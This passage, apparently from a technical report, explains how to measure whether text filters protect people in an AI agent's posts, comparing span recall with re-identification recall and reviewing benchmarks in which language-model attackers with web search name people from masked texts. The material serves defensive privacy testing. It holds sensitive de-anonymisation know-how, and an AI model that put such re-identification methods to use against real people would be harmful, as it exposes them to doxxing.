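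*AgentDoxx* shows how large this error can be. With an instruction to protect privacy, GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, named none of the subjects of unfiltered interviews, down from 95 per cent without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to zero, but the subject's name appeared in its search results for 62 per cent of the interviews. Across all the attackers, 58 per cent of the answers that withheld a name still described the person in detail, for instance by occupation and institution. Anyone could search for those details or give them to a model less likely to withhold the name.

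Leaving refusals out of the calculation helps. Suppose an attacker refuses 60 of 100 texts and names the right person in 20 of the other 40. Its success rate is 20 per cent of all texts but 50 per cent of those it attempted. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a study of agents that collect more data than their tasks require, the measured rate also rose for all ten agents when the calculation covered only completed tasks. The 50 per cent figure could still mislead if the attacker refused mainly the easiest or hardest texts, so it is safer to also test with an attacker that doesn't refuse.

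A tester also has to distinguish refusals from abstentions. If an attacker abstains because a proper search found no convincing match, that is evidence that the filter worked, but a refusal to do the task is not. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals and abstentions together for the interviewed scientists, reporting 22 in 33 attempts, so their nine apparent successes may understate how many of the scientists a determined attacker could name.

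### Baselines and lucky guesses

An attacker may also fail because it is weak. Running it on the unfiltered texts shows how many people it could have identified without the filter. These are some of the success rates in *AgentDoxx* on the 143 interviews, before and after Presidio masked names and other listed details:

| Attacker | Unfiltered | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, without search | 11.2% | 5.6% |
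| GPT-4.1 Mini, with search | 42.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning setting | 95.1% | 79.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 85.3% |

A tester who used only GPT-4.1 Mini without search could report that 94 per cent of the masked texts were safe, but this attacker also failed on 89 per cent of the texts before masking. Kimi K3 could still identify 85 per cent of the subjects after the same masking. The rates in the table are high partly because the sample contains only interviews in which at least one attacker had identified the subject.

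An empty-text baseline measures how often the attacker would be right without reading anything. Suppose it guesses the subject's sex correctly for 92 per cent of unfiltered texts, 70 per cent of filtered texts and 50 per cent of empty texts. Reading then adds 42 points to the attacker's success rate on unfiltered texts and 20 points on filtered ones, so the filter has removed about half of what the attacker could learn by reading. D'Entremont and colleagues apply the same principle when they count only information that goes beyond what an attacker could already infer. The empty-text rate is close to zero for naming someone on the open web, but it is 5 per cent for choosing from a list of 20 equally likely candidates.

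An attacker that makes more guesses will get more right by chance. *AgentDoxx* lets an attacker suggest several names for one interview, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash suggested 2,087 for the 822 interviews. Among the six strongest attackers with search, 18 to 45 per cent of suggested names were right. Of the names they suggested with high or very high confidence, 89 to 97 per cent were right. A real attacker could use the same ratings to decide which names to trust, so a tester should report success both overall and at a stated confidence level.

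Evaluators should also count wrong names separately, because a filter that misdirects attackers may protect the subject while exposing a stranger to suspicion. When an agent in *AgentDoxx* had the right person in its search results but settled on someone else, it named a specific wrong person 82 per cent of the time.

### Memorised texts and invented people

A test document may have been in the model's training data. TAB's court judgments are public, so a model might fill in a masked name it had memorized, which it could not do for a new draft about a private support request. Memorization would make the filter look worse than it is. A tester can reduce this problem by using texts published after the model's training cutoff, as Desai and colleagues did in some of their tests.

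An attacker model can identify a person from what it learned about them in training, even if the text being tested was not in its training data. The interviews in *AgentDoxx* were new, yet three attackers named between 15 and 28 per cent of the subjects without any search. This is a real risk for an agent's posts too, because anyone who uses the same model has access to the same knowledge. A tester can measure it by running the attacker with search switched off.

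Invented people avoid both kinds of memorisation and need no consent, but they don't work in a web-search test. No agent could find Robin Ashdown online, so the fault report would seem safe even if the filter removed nothing. Web-search tests need real subjects who have agreed to take part, or whose identities are already public.

### How quickly results age

Attack results go out of date quickly. In *AgentDoxx*, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) with web search named 27 per cent of the subjects from masked texts, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) named 79 per cent from the same texts. Some of that gap may reflect the choice of a small model in 2025. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, which may do better still.

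An attack result shows only what attackers could do at the time of the test, whereas a span score remains correct for the same filter and texts. Because a post can stay online for years, even a current attack result is closer to a minimum estimate of the risk. Testers who keep the filtered texts can repeat the attack with newer models. Including an older attacker in each round helps show whether a change in the score comes from the filter or the attackers.

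## Computing recall from re-identification outcomes

Estimates of k and attacker tests both sort texts into those that identify someone and those that don't. A scorer can turn that into a recall figure that counts people instead of details:

Re-identification recall = 1 − (people identifiable after filtering ÷ people identifiable before filtering)

According to *Evaluating the disclosure risk of anonymized documents* (2024), recall on marked details is still the standard estimate of the risk that remains after filtering. *No Intruder, no Validity* (2021) argues that precision and recall aren't enough, partly because a single missed detail can be enough to identify someone.

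Re-identification recall is calculated only from drafts that identify someone before filtering. If ten drafts each identify someone and the filter protects seven of those people, recall is 70 per cent. Adding 90 harmless drafts to the test would raise the share of drafts that identify nobody after filtering to 97 per cent, although the filter would be no better.

An attacker's answers vary between runs, so it may identify someone from a filtered text after failing on the original. Suppose it identifies 40 people before filtering and 12 afterwards, two of them new. The original contains everything in the filtered version, so those two people were also identifiable before filtering. The denominator should therefore be 42, which gives a recall of 1 − 12/42, or 71 per cent.

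Krčo and colleagues calculate a similar figure for individual details in RAT-Bench. They take the profiles in which the attacker could infer a given detail from the original text and report the share in which it no longer can after filtering.

### Ten drafts with 92 per cent span recall

Suppose ten drafts each identify a different person and contain 100 marked spans in all. A filter removes 92 of them. Three drafts each keep a birthdate and a full postcode, and two others each keep one harmless detail, such as a country of residence. Span recall is 92 per cent, but three of the ten people are still identifiable, so re-identification recall is 70 per cent.

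The same eight misses could fall differently:

| What the filter misses | People still identifiable | Span recall | Re-identification recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthdate and postcode in three drafts, one harmless detail in each of two others | 3 | 92% | 70% |
| Eight details in one draft | 1 | 92% | 90% |
| An email address in each of eight drafts | 8 | 92% | 20% |
| One harmless detail in each of eight drafts | 0 | 92% | 100% |

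Re-identification recall also shows which improvements matter. If a developer fixes the two harmless misses in the original example, span recall rises to 94 per cent but re-identification recall stays at 70 per cent. Catching the three postcodes instead would raise span recall to 95 per cent and re-identification recall to 100 per cent, because a birthdate alone fits about 2,000 people in Britain.

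### Deciding who is identifiable

The simplest rule counts a person as identifiable if any direct identifier remains. A program can apply this rule to marked texts in seconds, but the rule ignores quasi-identifiers. A filter that removes the name and email address from the fault report about Robin Ashdown would therefore count as fully protecting Ashdown.

A rule based on k gives the opposite result, since very few people share Ashdown's birthdate and postcode. An attacker rule counts a person as identifiable if the attacker names them. If Ashdown were a real person with little about them online, a web-search agent would probably fail, and the filter would get credit again.

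Krčo and colleagues combine the rules. If their attacker recovers any direct identifier, the person counts as re-identified. Otherwise, they apply their k = 5 threshold to the quasi-identifiers the attacker recovered. When they varied this threshold, the ranking of the four tools they tested stayed the same, though the rates changed at extreme settings.

All these rules also work for blocking filters, although span recall does not. A blocked draft identifies nobody, so a tester can compare a blocking filter with an editing one on the same drafts. A filter that blocks everything would score 100 per cent, so the tester should also report how many harmless drafts it blocked.

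### Counting people or averaging risks

One draft can describe several people. The 675 texts in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* describe 1,712 people, or about 2.5 per text. If a bug report describes a customer and the colleague who helped, a filter may hide one and leave the other identifiable, so the scorer should count each person separately.

That benchmark measures how many details about each person an attacker can still infer, and summarises the results in two ways:

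Collective protection rate = 1 − ΣAᵢ / ΣOᵢ

Individual protection rate = (1/N) × Σ(1 − Aᵢ/Oᵢ)

Oᵢ is the number of details about person i in the original, Aᵢ is the number the attacker can still infer, and N is the number of people. Suppose the attacker infers two of the customer's eight details and both of the colleague's two. The collective rate is 60 per cent, weighted towards the customer, who has eight of the ten details. The individual rate is the average of 75 and 0 per cent, or 37.5 per cent. It better reflects that the colleague got no protection.

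A scorer who has a risk for each person, such as the chance of a correct match, must also choose between counting the people above a threshold and adding up the risks. Suppose all ten people in a test start with a risk of 1. Filter A leaves every one of them with a risk of 0.19, while filter B leaves one person at 1 and the other nine at 0.01:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| People above a risk of 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
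| Recall by counting people | 100% | 90% |
| Sum of the ten risks | 1.9 | 1.09 |
| Recall by adding up risks | 81% | 89% |

Filter A does better on the count, but an attacker who tried to identify all ten people would expect to succeed more often after filter A than after filter B. However, filter B leaves one person fully exposed, and d'Entremont and colleagues describe the highest individual risk as particularly relevant to public releases. The count is therefore the better headline figure for an agent's public posts, and the sum is a useful check on whether many people are just below the threshold.

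### How misses compound

A draft is safe from direct identifiers only if the filter catches all of them. If it catches each one 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all of them falls quickly:

| Direct identifiers in the draft | Chance of catching all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |

To catch all five in 95 per cent of drafts, the filter would need to catch each identifier 99 per cent of the time.

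Misses are often not independent. For example, an unusual layout might make a filter miss every identifier in a draft. If all its misses coincided in this way, 95 per cent of drafts with five identifiers would be safe, compared with 75 per cent if no two misses fell in the same draft. The estimate of 77 per cent, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case.

Krčo and colleagues observed this compounding in their tests. TEM, a tool that replaces words at random with similar ones, failed on 33 per cent of texts with one direct identifier and 94 per cent of texts with five. If TEM had missed each identifier independently and at the same rate, it would have failed on 86 per cent of the texts with five. One possible reason for the gap is that some types of identifier are harder to hide than others, and a text with five types is more likely to include a hard one.

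Clinical records can contain many more identifiers. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* compares three ways of replacing identifiers with invented ones. At a miss rate of 5 per cent, two of them exposed personal data in close to 100 per cent of documents.

### Converting recall to a probability of re-identification

In *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016) present a method for estimating re-identification risk from a filter's recall without running an attack. They developed the method for tools that remove personal details from medical records.

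They begin with all-or-nothing recall, the share of documents in which the tool catches every instance of an identifier. In their example, 100 documents contain 250 mentions of patients' surnames and the tool catches 230, or 92 per cent. If the 20 misses fall in 20 different documents, all-or-nothing recall is 80 per cent. The gap was much larger on a standard set of hospital records, where their tool caught 80 per cent of direct identifiers but caught all of them in only 19 per cent of documents.

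#### The two formulas

For direct identifiers, the probability that a document exposes at least one is:

P(direct) = 1 − Π(1 − wᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

Here wᵢ is the share of documents that contain identifier type i, and rᵢ is the all-or-nothing recall for that type. The product runs over all types. Suppose every document contains a name, for which recall is 0.95, and 40 per cent contain an email address, for which recall is 0.90. The probability is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.96), or 8.8 per cent.

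For quasi-identifiers, Scaiano and colleagues assume that a reader needs at least two:

P(quasi) = P(X ≥ 2), where X ~ Binomial(n, 1 − r^m)

The average document contains n different quasi-identifiers, each mentioned m times, and r is span recall across all of them. A quasi-identifier is exposed if the tool misses any of its mentions, which happens with probability 1 − r^m. With three quasi-identifiers, one mention of each and a recall of 0.90, the probability that at least two are exposed is 2.8 per cent. With two mentions of each, the probability rises to 9.5 per cent.

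The formulas rest on several assumptions:

- each document describes one patient, and each patient has one document;
- any missed direct identifier is enough to identify the patient;
- any two missed quasi-identifiers are also enough;
- details that the tool catches reveal nothing;
- the tool's misses are independent.

Most of these make the estimate conservative. On the hospital records, the quasi-identifier formula gave 47 per cent, but the tool left two or more quasi-identifiers in only 37 per cent of documents. However, the formula treats every pair alike, so a state and a year count as much as a postcode and a birthdate. It also misses cases where one detail is enough to identify someone, a problem Scaiano and colleagues acknowledge for very rare diseases.

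#### Allowances for hiding and for attempts

Some tools replace real details with invented ones, so a reader may not know which names in a record are real. Scaiano and colleagues multiply the chance of each leak by h, the probability that a reader recognises it, which they set at 0.1 based on earlier experiments. They apply this discount only if recall is at least 0.9 for direct identifiers or 0.7 for quasi-identifiers, because readers might spot the real details more easily if many remained.

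In the examples above, the discount reduces the direct-identifier risk from 8.8 to 0.9 per cent. It reduces the quasi-identifier risk from 2.8 to 0.03 per cent, because the reader has to recognise two leaks and the discount applies to both. For data that isn't public, the framework also multiplies the result by the probability that someone attempts an attack.

Scaiano and colleagues tested the method on 120 documents from the University of Michigan Medical School. The tool missed 2.4 per cent of direct identifiers and 12.4 per cent of quasi-identifiers, but the estimated probabilities of re-identification were only 0.74 and 0.22 per cent. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in Privacy Analytics, a company that develops such software.

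These low probabilities don't apply to an agent's posts. If a filter replaces each date it finds with "[date]", any date still in the text is obviously real, so h is 1. Even if the filter uses invented replacements, a model with web search can check which details fit a real person. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* applies the framework to a secure research environment and puts the probabilities of recognition and of access by an attacker close to zero, but anyone can access a public post.

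The threshold is also lenient. Scaiano and colleagues accept a quasi-identifier risk of up to 0.2, derived from the k = 5 rule. But they apply it to the average risk across documents, so a tool could pass while leaving one patient in five fully exposed and the rest safe. They note that some publishers of health data require groups of 11 or 20 for public releases.

Under the framework, a tool passes only if the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is below the threshold. A test on only ten drafts can establish little by this approach, because a measured recall of 70 per cent would have an approximate 95 per cent interval of 42 to 98 per cent.

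### Leakage by document

Other researchers count documents with at least one missed identifier but don't estimate who is identifiable. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* defines recall as the share of identifying clinical notes from which the tool removes every personal detail. *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation of a tool for Greek medical text, reports both ordinary recall and the share of notes with at least one remaining identifier.

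Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov (2026), in *LeakageBench*, apply this approach to images of business documents such as invoices and letters. Their benchmark has 500 pages with 11,954 marked details. The main measure is:

DocLeak = pages with at least one missed detail ÷ pages with at least one marked detail

They calculate recall twice, first for all details and then for critical ones only. Critical details are direct identifiers and what they call linkage keys, such as customer or invoice numbers that someone could look up. Dates, places and organisations count only in the first calculation.

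All 14 tested configurations leaked critical details on at least 96.8 per cent of pages. This is only partly because misses compound across the details on a page. A page has 8.6 critical details on average, so a tool that caught each one independently with 95 per cent probability would still leak on about a third of pages. The tools missed far more than 5 per cent of critical details, and even the one with the fewest misses per leaking page missed about 66 per cent.

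However, many of these misses may not expose anything. The box a tool draws around a detail counts only if its overlap with the annotator's box is at least 75 per cent of the area the two boxes cover together. A box that is too large therefore fails, even if it would hide the text completely. For GPT-5.5 with a tool for cropping and zooming, nearly 99 per cent of the missed critical details had a box that overlapped them but not closely enough. When the required overlap was 50 per cent, the model's leakage rate fell from 96.8 to 77.5 per cent. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't directly measure how much of the text a box covers.

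DocLeak is also stricter than re-identification recall because one leaked invoice number counts as much as a full name and address. In the ten-draft example, five drafts contain a miss, so DocLeak is 50 per cent, even though only three people are identifiable. DocLeak suits a publisher who wants no listed detail to get through, but if many of the misses are harmless, it overstates how many people a reader could identify.

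### When span recall understates protection

In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) describe a real case in which most misses were harmless. They trained a model to remove names from reports of suspected side effects sent to Britain's Yellow Card scheme. Of 5,042 test reports, 71 contained names. The model caught 155 of the 179 words or initials that made up those names, a recall of 87 per cent. In 13 of the 71 reports, it missed at least one word or initial.

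An expert then read the 13 reports. In one, the missed name was probably enough to identify someone by itself, and in two others it could when combined with the rest of the text. The other ten exposed only things like initials or part of a name. Ordinary recall understated the protection because the model was worst at short words, many of which were initials that seldom identify anyone. Its recall was 75 per cent on words of up to three characters and 94 per cent on longer ones.

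If all 71 reports identified someone before filtering, re-identification recall was 68 out of 71, or 96 per cent. But Meldau and colleagues assessed identifiability only in the reports with misses, and some of the others may also have contained only initials. If only 30 reports identified someone before filtering, recall would be 90 per cent. To calculate recall, a tester therefore has to assess the original texts as well. The result also depends on one expert's judgement, and an attacker with web search might get a different result.

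### Pooling posts about the same person

Scoring each draft separately can overstate a filter's recall, because readers can combine details from several posts. Suppose an agent posts three updates about each of four customers. After filtering, every post fits hundreds of people, so re-identification recall by draft is 100 per cent. But one customer's three posts together give a postcode, a birth year and an occupation, and another customer's posts reveal as much when combined. Two of the four customers are still identifiable, so recall by person is 50 per cent.

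In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this problem, with 50 invented social media users who have ten posts each. The posts reveal 781 private details, of which 8 per cent are explicit, 29 per cent are implied and 63 per cent emerge only across posts. A post-by-post score would miss that last group. The team planned the clues using patterns from real accounts, so these shares don't measure how common such leaks are online.

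To pool posts, the tester groups all the filtered texts about one person, then estimates k or runs the attacker on the whole group. The count before filtering should use the original texts in the same groups. Pooling is appropriate only if a reader could tell that the posts concern the same person, for instance from a shared fault number or username. Otherwise, pooling overstates the risk.

A live filter has a harder task, because it needs a record of what the agent has already published about each person, which is itself sensitive. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) describes a possible solution in which two servers together count how many people in a database match all the details a user has disclosed, and return only whether the count is below a threshold. Neither server learns the details or the count, as long as they don't share what they hold. The system still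 needs a database that covers the right population and records the relevant details.

Pooled posts can also reveal sensitive facts without changing the number of identifiable people. Peng and colleagues measure this with a score that weights each detail:

Privacy exposure score = Σ(g × s) / Σs

For each detail, g runs from 0 to 1 and measures how precisely the attacker inferred it, so a correct city scores less than a correct address. The weight s runs from 1 to 5 and reflects how sensitive the detail is for that person. This score is useful alongside re-identification recall, which counts a person exposed in a post about a booking form the same as one exposed in a post about an illness.

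### Dependence on the attacker and the population

One objection to re-identification recall is that it depends on the attacker the tester chooses. The success rates in *AgentDoxx* give Presidio a re-identification recall of 50 per cent against GPT-4.1 Mini without web search, but only 12 per cent against Kimi K3 on the same masked texts. A tester could therefore make a filter look better by choosing a weak attacker.

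The choice of population can change the result just as much. Suppose the two harmless details in the ten-draft example were an occupation and a home town. Each would fit thousands of people in Britain, but if the population were the customers of a small company, each might fit only one person, and re-identification recall would drop from 70 to 50 per cent.

Span recall also depends on which details are chosen for marking, but anyone with the marked texts can check it exactly. It therefore makes sense to publish both scores, along with the attacker, the population and the rule for counting someone as identifiable.

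Comparisons between filters may be less sensitive to these choices than the scores are. When *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* replaced its attacker with two other language models, the ranking of 19 filter configurations hardly changed (rank correlation above 0.98). All three attackers were general-purpose models that inferred details from the text, so the result may not hold for attackers that search the web or know the subject.

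The intruder test on Google searches is a good example of how to publish assumptions. D'Entremont and colleagues based their threshold on the assumption that five independent teams would attack the data, then recalculated the risk under other assumptions. The risk exceeded the threshold in some of these scenarios, such as when they treated every uncertain match as correct. They considered such scenarios too extreme to support strong conclusions, but readers who disagree can see how the risk changes.

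For the ten drafts, a tester could report a span recall of 92 per cent (92 of 100 spans) and a re-identification recall of 70 per cent (seven of ten people). The tester could also state that a person counts as identifiable if a direct identifier remains or if fewer than five people in Britain fit the text. A reader more worried about colleagues than strangers would then know to repeat the count with a smaller population.

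## Results on test texts built from census records

Comparing filters by how well they protect people requires texts about people with known details and an estimate of how many others share those details. Krčo and colleagues used a US census survey for both when they built RAT-Bench, then ran 12 filters on the same texts. They measured how often a reader could still identify someone after filtering, and how much this depended on how the text expressed each detail.

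### From a survey record to a conversation

RAT-Bench takes its people from the 2010 Public Use Microdata Sample, a file of individual answers to the American Community Survey. It uses nine quasi-identifiers: state of residence, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. The file gives ages but not birthdays, so the team added a random day and month.

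For each test person, a program picks five of the nine quasi-identifiers at random and draws a record, favouring rare combinations of values. It keeps the record only if a reader who knew all five details would have more than a 90 per cent chance of matching them to the right American. Every test person is therefore nearly unique before the text is filtered.

The team invented the direct identifiers, which are names, Social Security numbers, credit card numbers, phone numbers, addresses and email addresses. Where possible, these match the record, so a phone number has an area code from the right state. The addresses belong to restaurants, so no text contains a real home address.

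GPT-4.1 then wrote conversations around these details, set in a doctor's appointment, a chatbot session or an online meeting. There are 100 English conversations for each of three ways of expressing a detail:

| Form | State of residence | Marital status |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "I live in the state of California" | "I am divorced" |
| Non-standard | "I've been in cali for as long as I remember" | "I'm not married any more" |
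| Implied | "I usually catch the BART when going to work" | "Things shifted after Amy and I split up" |

BART is the rail network around San Francisco. Each standard or non-standard conversation contains five quasi-identifiers and one direct identifier. The implied conversations contain only quasi-identifiers, because people don't realistically hint at a phone number.

These conversations are more like the material an agent works from than the posts it writes. An agent would normally write a date or an email address in the standard form, so the results for standard details are the most relevant to its own wording. The results for non-standard details matter when it quotes a caller who reads out a number digit by digit, and the results for implied details matter when it retells someone's story.

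### The attack and its score

After a filter edits a conversation, an attacker, again GPT-4.1, guesses each detail in the original. A program then compares the guesses with the record. Numbers must match exactly, but text can differ slightly in wording.

If the attacker recovers the direct identifier, the person's risk is 1. Otherwise, the risk is the chance that a match is the right person, which the program calculates by applying Rocher and colleagues' correctness formula to the quasi-identifiers that the attacker guessed correctly. The person counts as re-identified if the risk is above 0.2, the equivalent of k = 5.

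Suppose the attacker recovers a man's sex, full birthdate, state of six million residents, and an occupation held by one person in 500. If these details are independent, an average of about 0.2 other people share all four, so a match would be correct about 90 per cent of the time. If the filter hides only the occupation, about 103 other people share the remaining details, and the chance of a correct match drops to 1 per cent. The man then counts as protected, although three of his four details are still readable.

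The rule gives the attacker one unrealistic advantage, because the program discards wrong guesses before it calculates the risk. A real attacker wouldn't know which guesses were wrong. An attacker with the right state, sex and birthdate but the wrong occupation would search for all four together and probably find nobody, or the wrong person.

The score covers only the details on the benchmark's list. One published conversation is with a student in Minnesota who studies environmental science, works part-time in a bakery and has a roommate who takes classes at Carlson, a business school. A reader who knew the campus could use all of that to help identify the student, but none of it affects the score.

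### Results for 12 filters

The next table shows the share of people the attacker could still re-identify, for eight of the filters. The last three columns give re-identification recall for whole people, which Krčo and colleagues don't publish but which can be calculated from these shares. For example, the attacker re-identified 98 people from the unfiltered non-standard texts and 77 after Presidio had edited them, so Presidio's recall is 1 − 77/98, or 21 per cent.

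| Filter | Rate, standard | Rate, non-standard | Rate, implied | Recall, standard | Recall, non-standard | Recall, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 98% | 32% | – | – | – |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% | 78% | 66% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% | 74% | 41% | 41% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% | 63% | 9% | 9% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% | 61% | 44% | 0% |
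| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% | 59% | 21% | 6% |
| UniNER | 41% | 81% | 37% | 59% | 17% | −16% |
| GPT-4.1, Rescriber prompt | 45% | 76% | 30% | 55% | 22% | 6% |
| GLiNER | 67% | 71% | 28% | 33% | 28% | 13% |

Azure is Microsoft's cloud service for detecting personal data. The tools Scrubadub, Textwash, UniNER and GLiNER look for listed categories of text. The two GPT-4.1 rows differ only in their prompts. Anthropic's prompt is an instruction to replace all identifying information with "XXX", while the Rescriber prompt lists categories to find.

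Every filter in the table did worse on non-standard details than on standard ones. For example, Scrubadub missed an email address that a speaker gave as "at g mail dot com", and GPT-4.1 left in a phone number spelled out in words. Presidio's recall fell from 59 to 21 per cent, although the people in both sets of texts had the same kinds of details.

The results for implied details need more caution. UniNER's negative recall means that the attacker identified five more people after filtering than before. Removing words can't make someone more identifiable, so the difference probably comes from variation in the attacker's guesses. Presidio's 6 per cent reflects a difference of only two texts. These figures support only the conclusion that most of the filters did little or nothing against implied details, while Azure and GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt may have helped somewhat.

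### How one masked detail can protect a person

Krčo and colleagues also report recall for each type of detail, based on what the attacker could still infer. Most filters had high recall for direct identifiers in standard form. Most exceeded 30 to 40 per cent for dates of birth, and some also did fairly well on state and race in standard texts. Recall for the other quasi-identifiers rarely exceeded 20 per cent, and when details were only implied, it was mostly below 10 per cent.

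A filter can protect 59 per cent of people while hiding few of their quasi-identifiers because hiding one detail can be enough. For the man in the earlier example, hiding only his birthdate would have left about 6,000 other people who fit his other three details. Filters look for dates because nearly every list of personal data includes them, and a full birthdate is often the most identifying detail in the text.

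This protection depends on the filter finding the right detail. If a draft gives a postcode and a rare occupation but no birthdate, high recall on dates does not help. To predict performance on other texts, a tester therefore needs the recall for each type of detail as well as the person-level rate.

Filters also miss the two kinds of identifier under different conditions. In standard texts, filters usually caught the direct identifier, so most of the remaining risk came from quasi-identifiers. When a text contained one standard direct identifier and nothing else, GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt missed it 1 per cent of the time, so almost all of its 26 per cent re-identification rate must come from quasi-identifiers. In non-standard texts, missed direct identifiers caused most of the re-identifications for tools such as Presidio and Scrubadub. The language models were better at recognising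 spelled-out names and addresses.

Re-identification risk rose as texts contained more quasi-identifiers. When a text stated all nine quasi-identifiers in standard form, Presidio left 60 per cent of people identifiable, even without a direct identifier. When a text stated all nine in non-standard form, the rate was above 60 per cent for all four filters in that test, including Azure and GPT-4.1. The same filter is therefore likely to give less protection when an agent writes a detailed case history than when it writes a short fault report.

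### Filters that remove too much

Azure had the lowest rates on standard and non-standard texts, but it also removed many harmless words. In a published example about a student applying to a science programme, it masked "youth", "program" and the speaker label "Target".

Some of this damage may come from how the test applied Azure's output. In the same example, "know" became "k\*\*\*" and "None" became "N\*\*\*", which suggests that the test program blanked out flagged strings such as "now" and "one" wherever they occurred, even inside other words. That would exaggerate the damage Azure does, and might also exaggerate the protection it gives, since flagging a name once would remove every repetition of it.

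In the published example, GLiNER masks words throughout roughly the first third of the conversation and nothing after that, not even the student's phone number. The model seems to have processed only the beginning of the text. If this happened in other conversations too, GLiNER's poor results partly reflect a limit on input length, which a tester could avoid by splitting long texts into pieces.

Krčo and colleagues measure damage with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences the filtered text shares with the original. Azure protected the most people, leaving 28 per cent identifiable on average across standard and non-standard details, but its BLEU score was low. GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt kept more of the text but left 42 per cent identifiable. The team considers this a better balance between protection and damage, though it takes more computing power. BLEU treats all words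 alike, so it doesn't measure whether a post still serves its purpose. If a filter removes the word "postcode" from a fault report, the BLEU score stays high, but developers can no longer tell which field is broken.

An agent can also write a new summary instead of editing the original. The team tested a prompt from Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models. The prompt limits the summary to two sentences and forbids names and other proper nouns. Only 4 per cent of people were identifiable from the summaries of standard texts. This is unsurprising because two sentences leave little room for personal details, but a short summary may be all that readers of a public bug tracker need.

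### Tuning a filter to the test

The clearest warning for anyone judging a reported figure comes from an iterative filter designed by Staab and colleagues. In this method, a simulated attacker guesses personal details from the text, and a language model edits the text to defeat the guesses. The two steps then repeat. The filter needs a list of the types of detail to protect, and Krčo and colleagues tried four lists:

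| List given to the filter | Standard | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's 15 types of detail | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Those 15 and 10 others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's standard list | 56% | 84% | 26% |
| No filter | 100% | 98% | 32% |

The filter's re-identification recall on standard texts was 98 per cent with the benchmark's own list of details and 44 per cent with Presidio's list, with nothing else changed. Presidio itself achieved 59 per cent. A developer could therefore copy the test's list and report 98 per cent, while someone who used the filter on other kinds of detail might get less than half that recall.

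The same effect appears with a simple prompt. In a test on 50 texts, GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt left 30 per cent of people identifiable from standard details. When the team named all 15 types of detail in the prompt, the rate fell to 14 per cent.

If a developer knows that an agent's drafts contain postcodes and occupations, the filter's list should include them. The filter still performed well with ten extra types on the list, which suggests that a few unnecessary entries do little harm. But no list can cover everything, and details like winning last year's scarecrow contest are unlikely to be on one. For those, the result with five random types is a better guide than the result with all 15.

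The 2 per cent figure has another weakness. GPT-4.1 edited the texts, simulated an attacker during editing and then carried out the final attack. The filter could therefore check its edits against the same model that later scored it. A different attacker might find clues that GPT-4.1 misses both times. The conversations, code and a leaderboard are also public, so developers can adjust a filter until it does well on these particular texts.

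### Spanish, Chinese and Malaysian texts

The team also generated 50 conversations each in Spanish and Simplified Chinese, with details in standard form, and adapted three filters to each language. These are the shares of people who remained identifiable, alongside the English results for the same profiles:

| Filter | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic's prompt | 24% | 26% | 24% |
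| Presidio | 48% | 88% | 86% |

The rates for Azure and GPT-4.1 hardly changed, while Presidio's almost doubled. Presidio relies on a separate language-specific model to find names and places, and Krčo and colleagues attribute its drop in performance to weaker models for languages other than English. An English test is therefore weak evidence of how well such a tool would protect people in an agent's Spanish posts.

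Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, adapted the benchmark to Malaysia. They used census records from 2000 to generate 400,000 artificial records with similar patterns, then selected 100 nearly unique people. The direct identifiers include Malaysian ones such as national identity card numbers, tax numbers and pension fund numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the conversations, in Malaysian English and in Malay, and also carried out the attacks. The shares of people it re-identified were:

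| Filter | English, standard | English, non-standard | English, implied | Malay, standard | Malay, non-standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 91% | 35% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's prompt | 21% | 24% | 7% | 20% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Rescriber prompt | 21% | 31% | 1% | 8% | 37% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 18% | 59% | 18% | 42% | 83% |
| Presidio | 40% | 50% | 2% | 52% | 28% |

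OpenAI's Privacy Filter did slightly better than the others on standard details in Malaysian English. On non-standard details, its re-identification recall was 35 per cent (1 − 59/91), and in Malay it was 14 per cent. The 98 per cent token recall in OpenAI's announcement would therefore be a poor guide for someone publishing posts in Malay.

Presidio's 28 per cent on non-standard Malay texts looks better than it is, because the tool destroyed most of the text. Its BLEU score was 0.17 in Malay, compared with 0.82 in Malaysian English. Even so, it left a pension fund number readable in one example.

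Presidio reduced the rate for implied details from 35 to 2 per cent in the Malaysian test, but only from 32 to 30 per cent in the American one. This may be because the instructions for the Malaysian conversations suggest hinting at a person's state or ethnicity through the names of towns and festivals. A tool that looks for names may catch those more easily than hints about daily life. Whatever the reason, a result for "implied details" can't be carried over from one set of texts to another.

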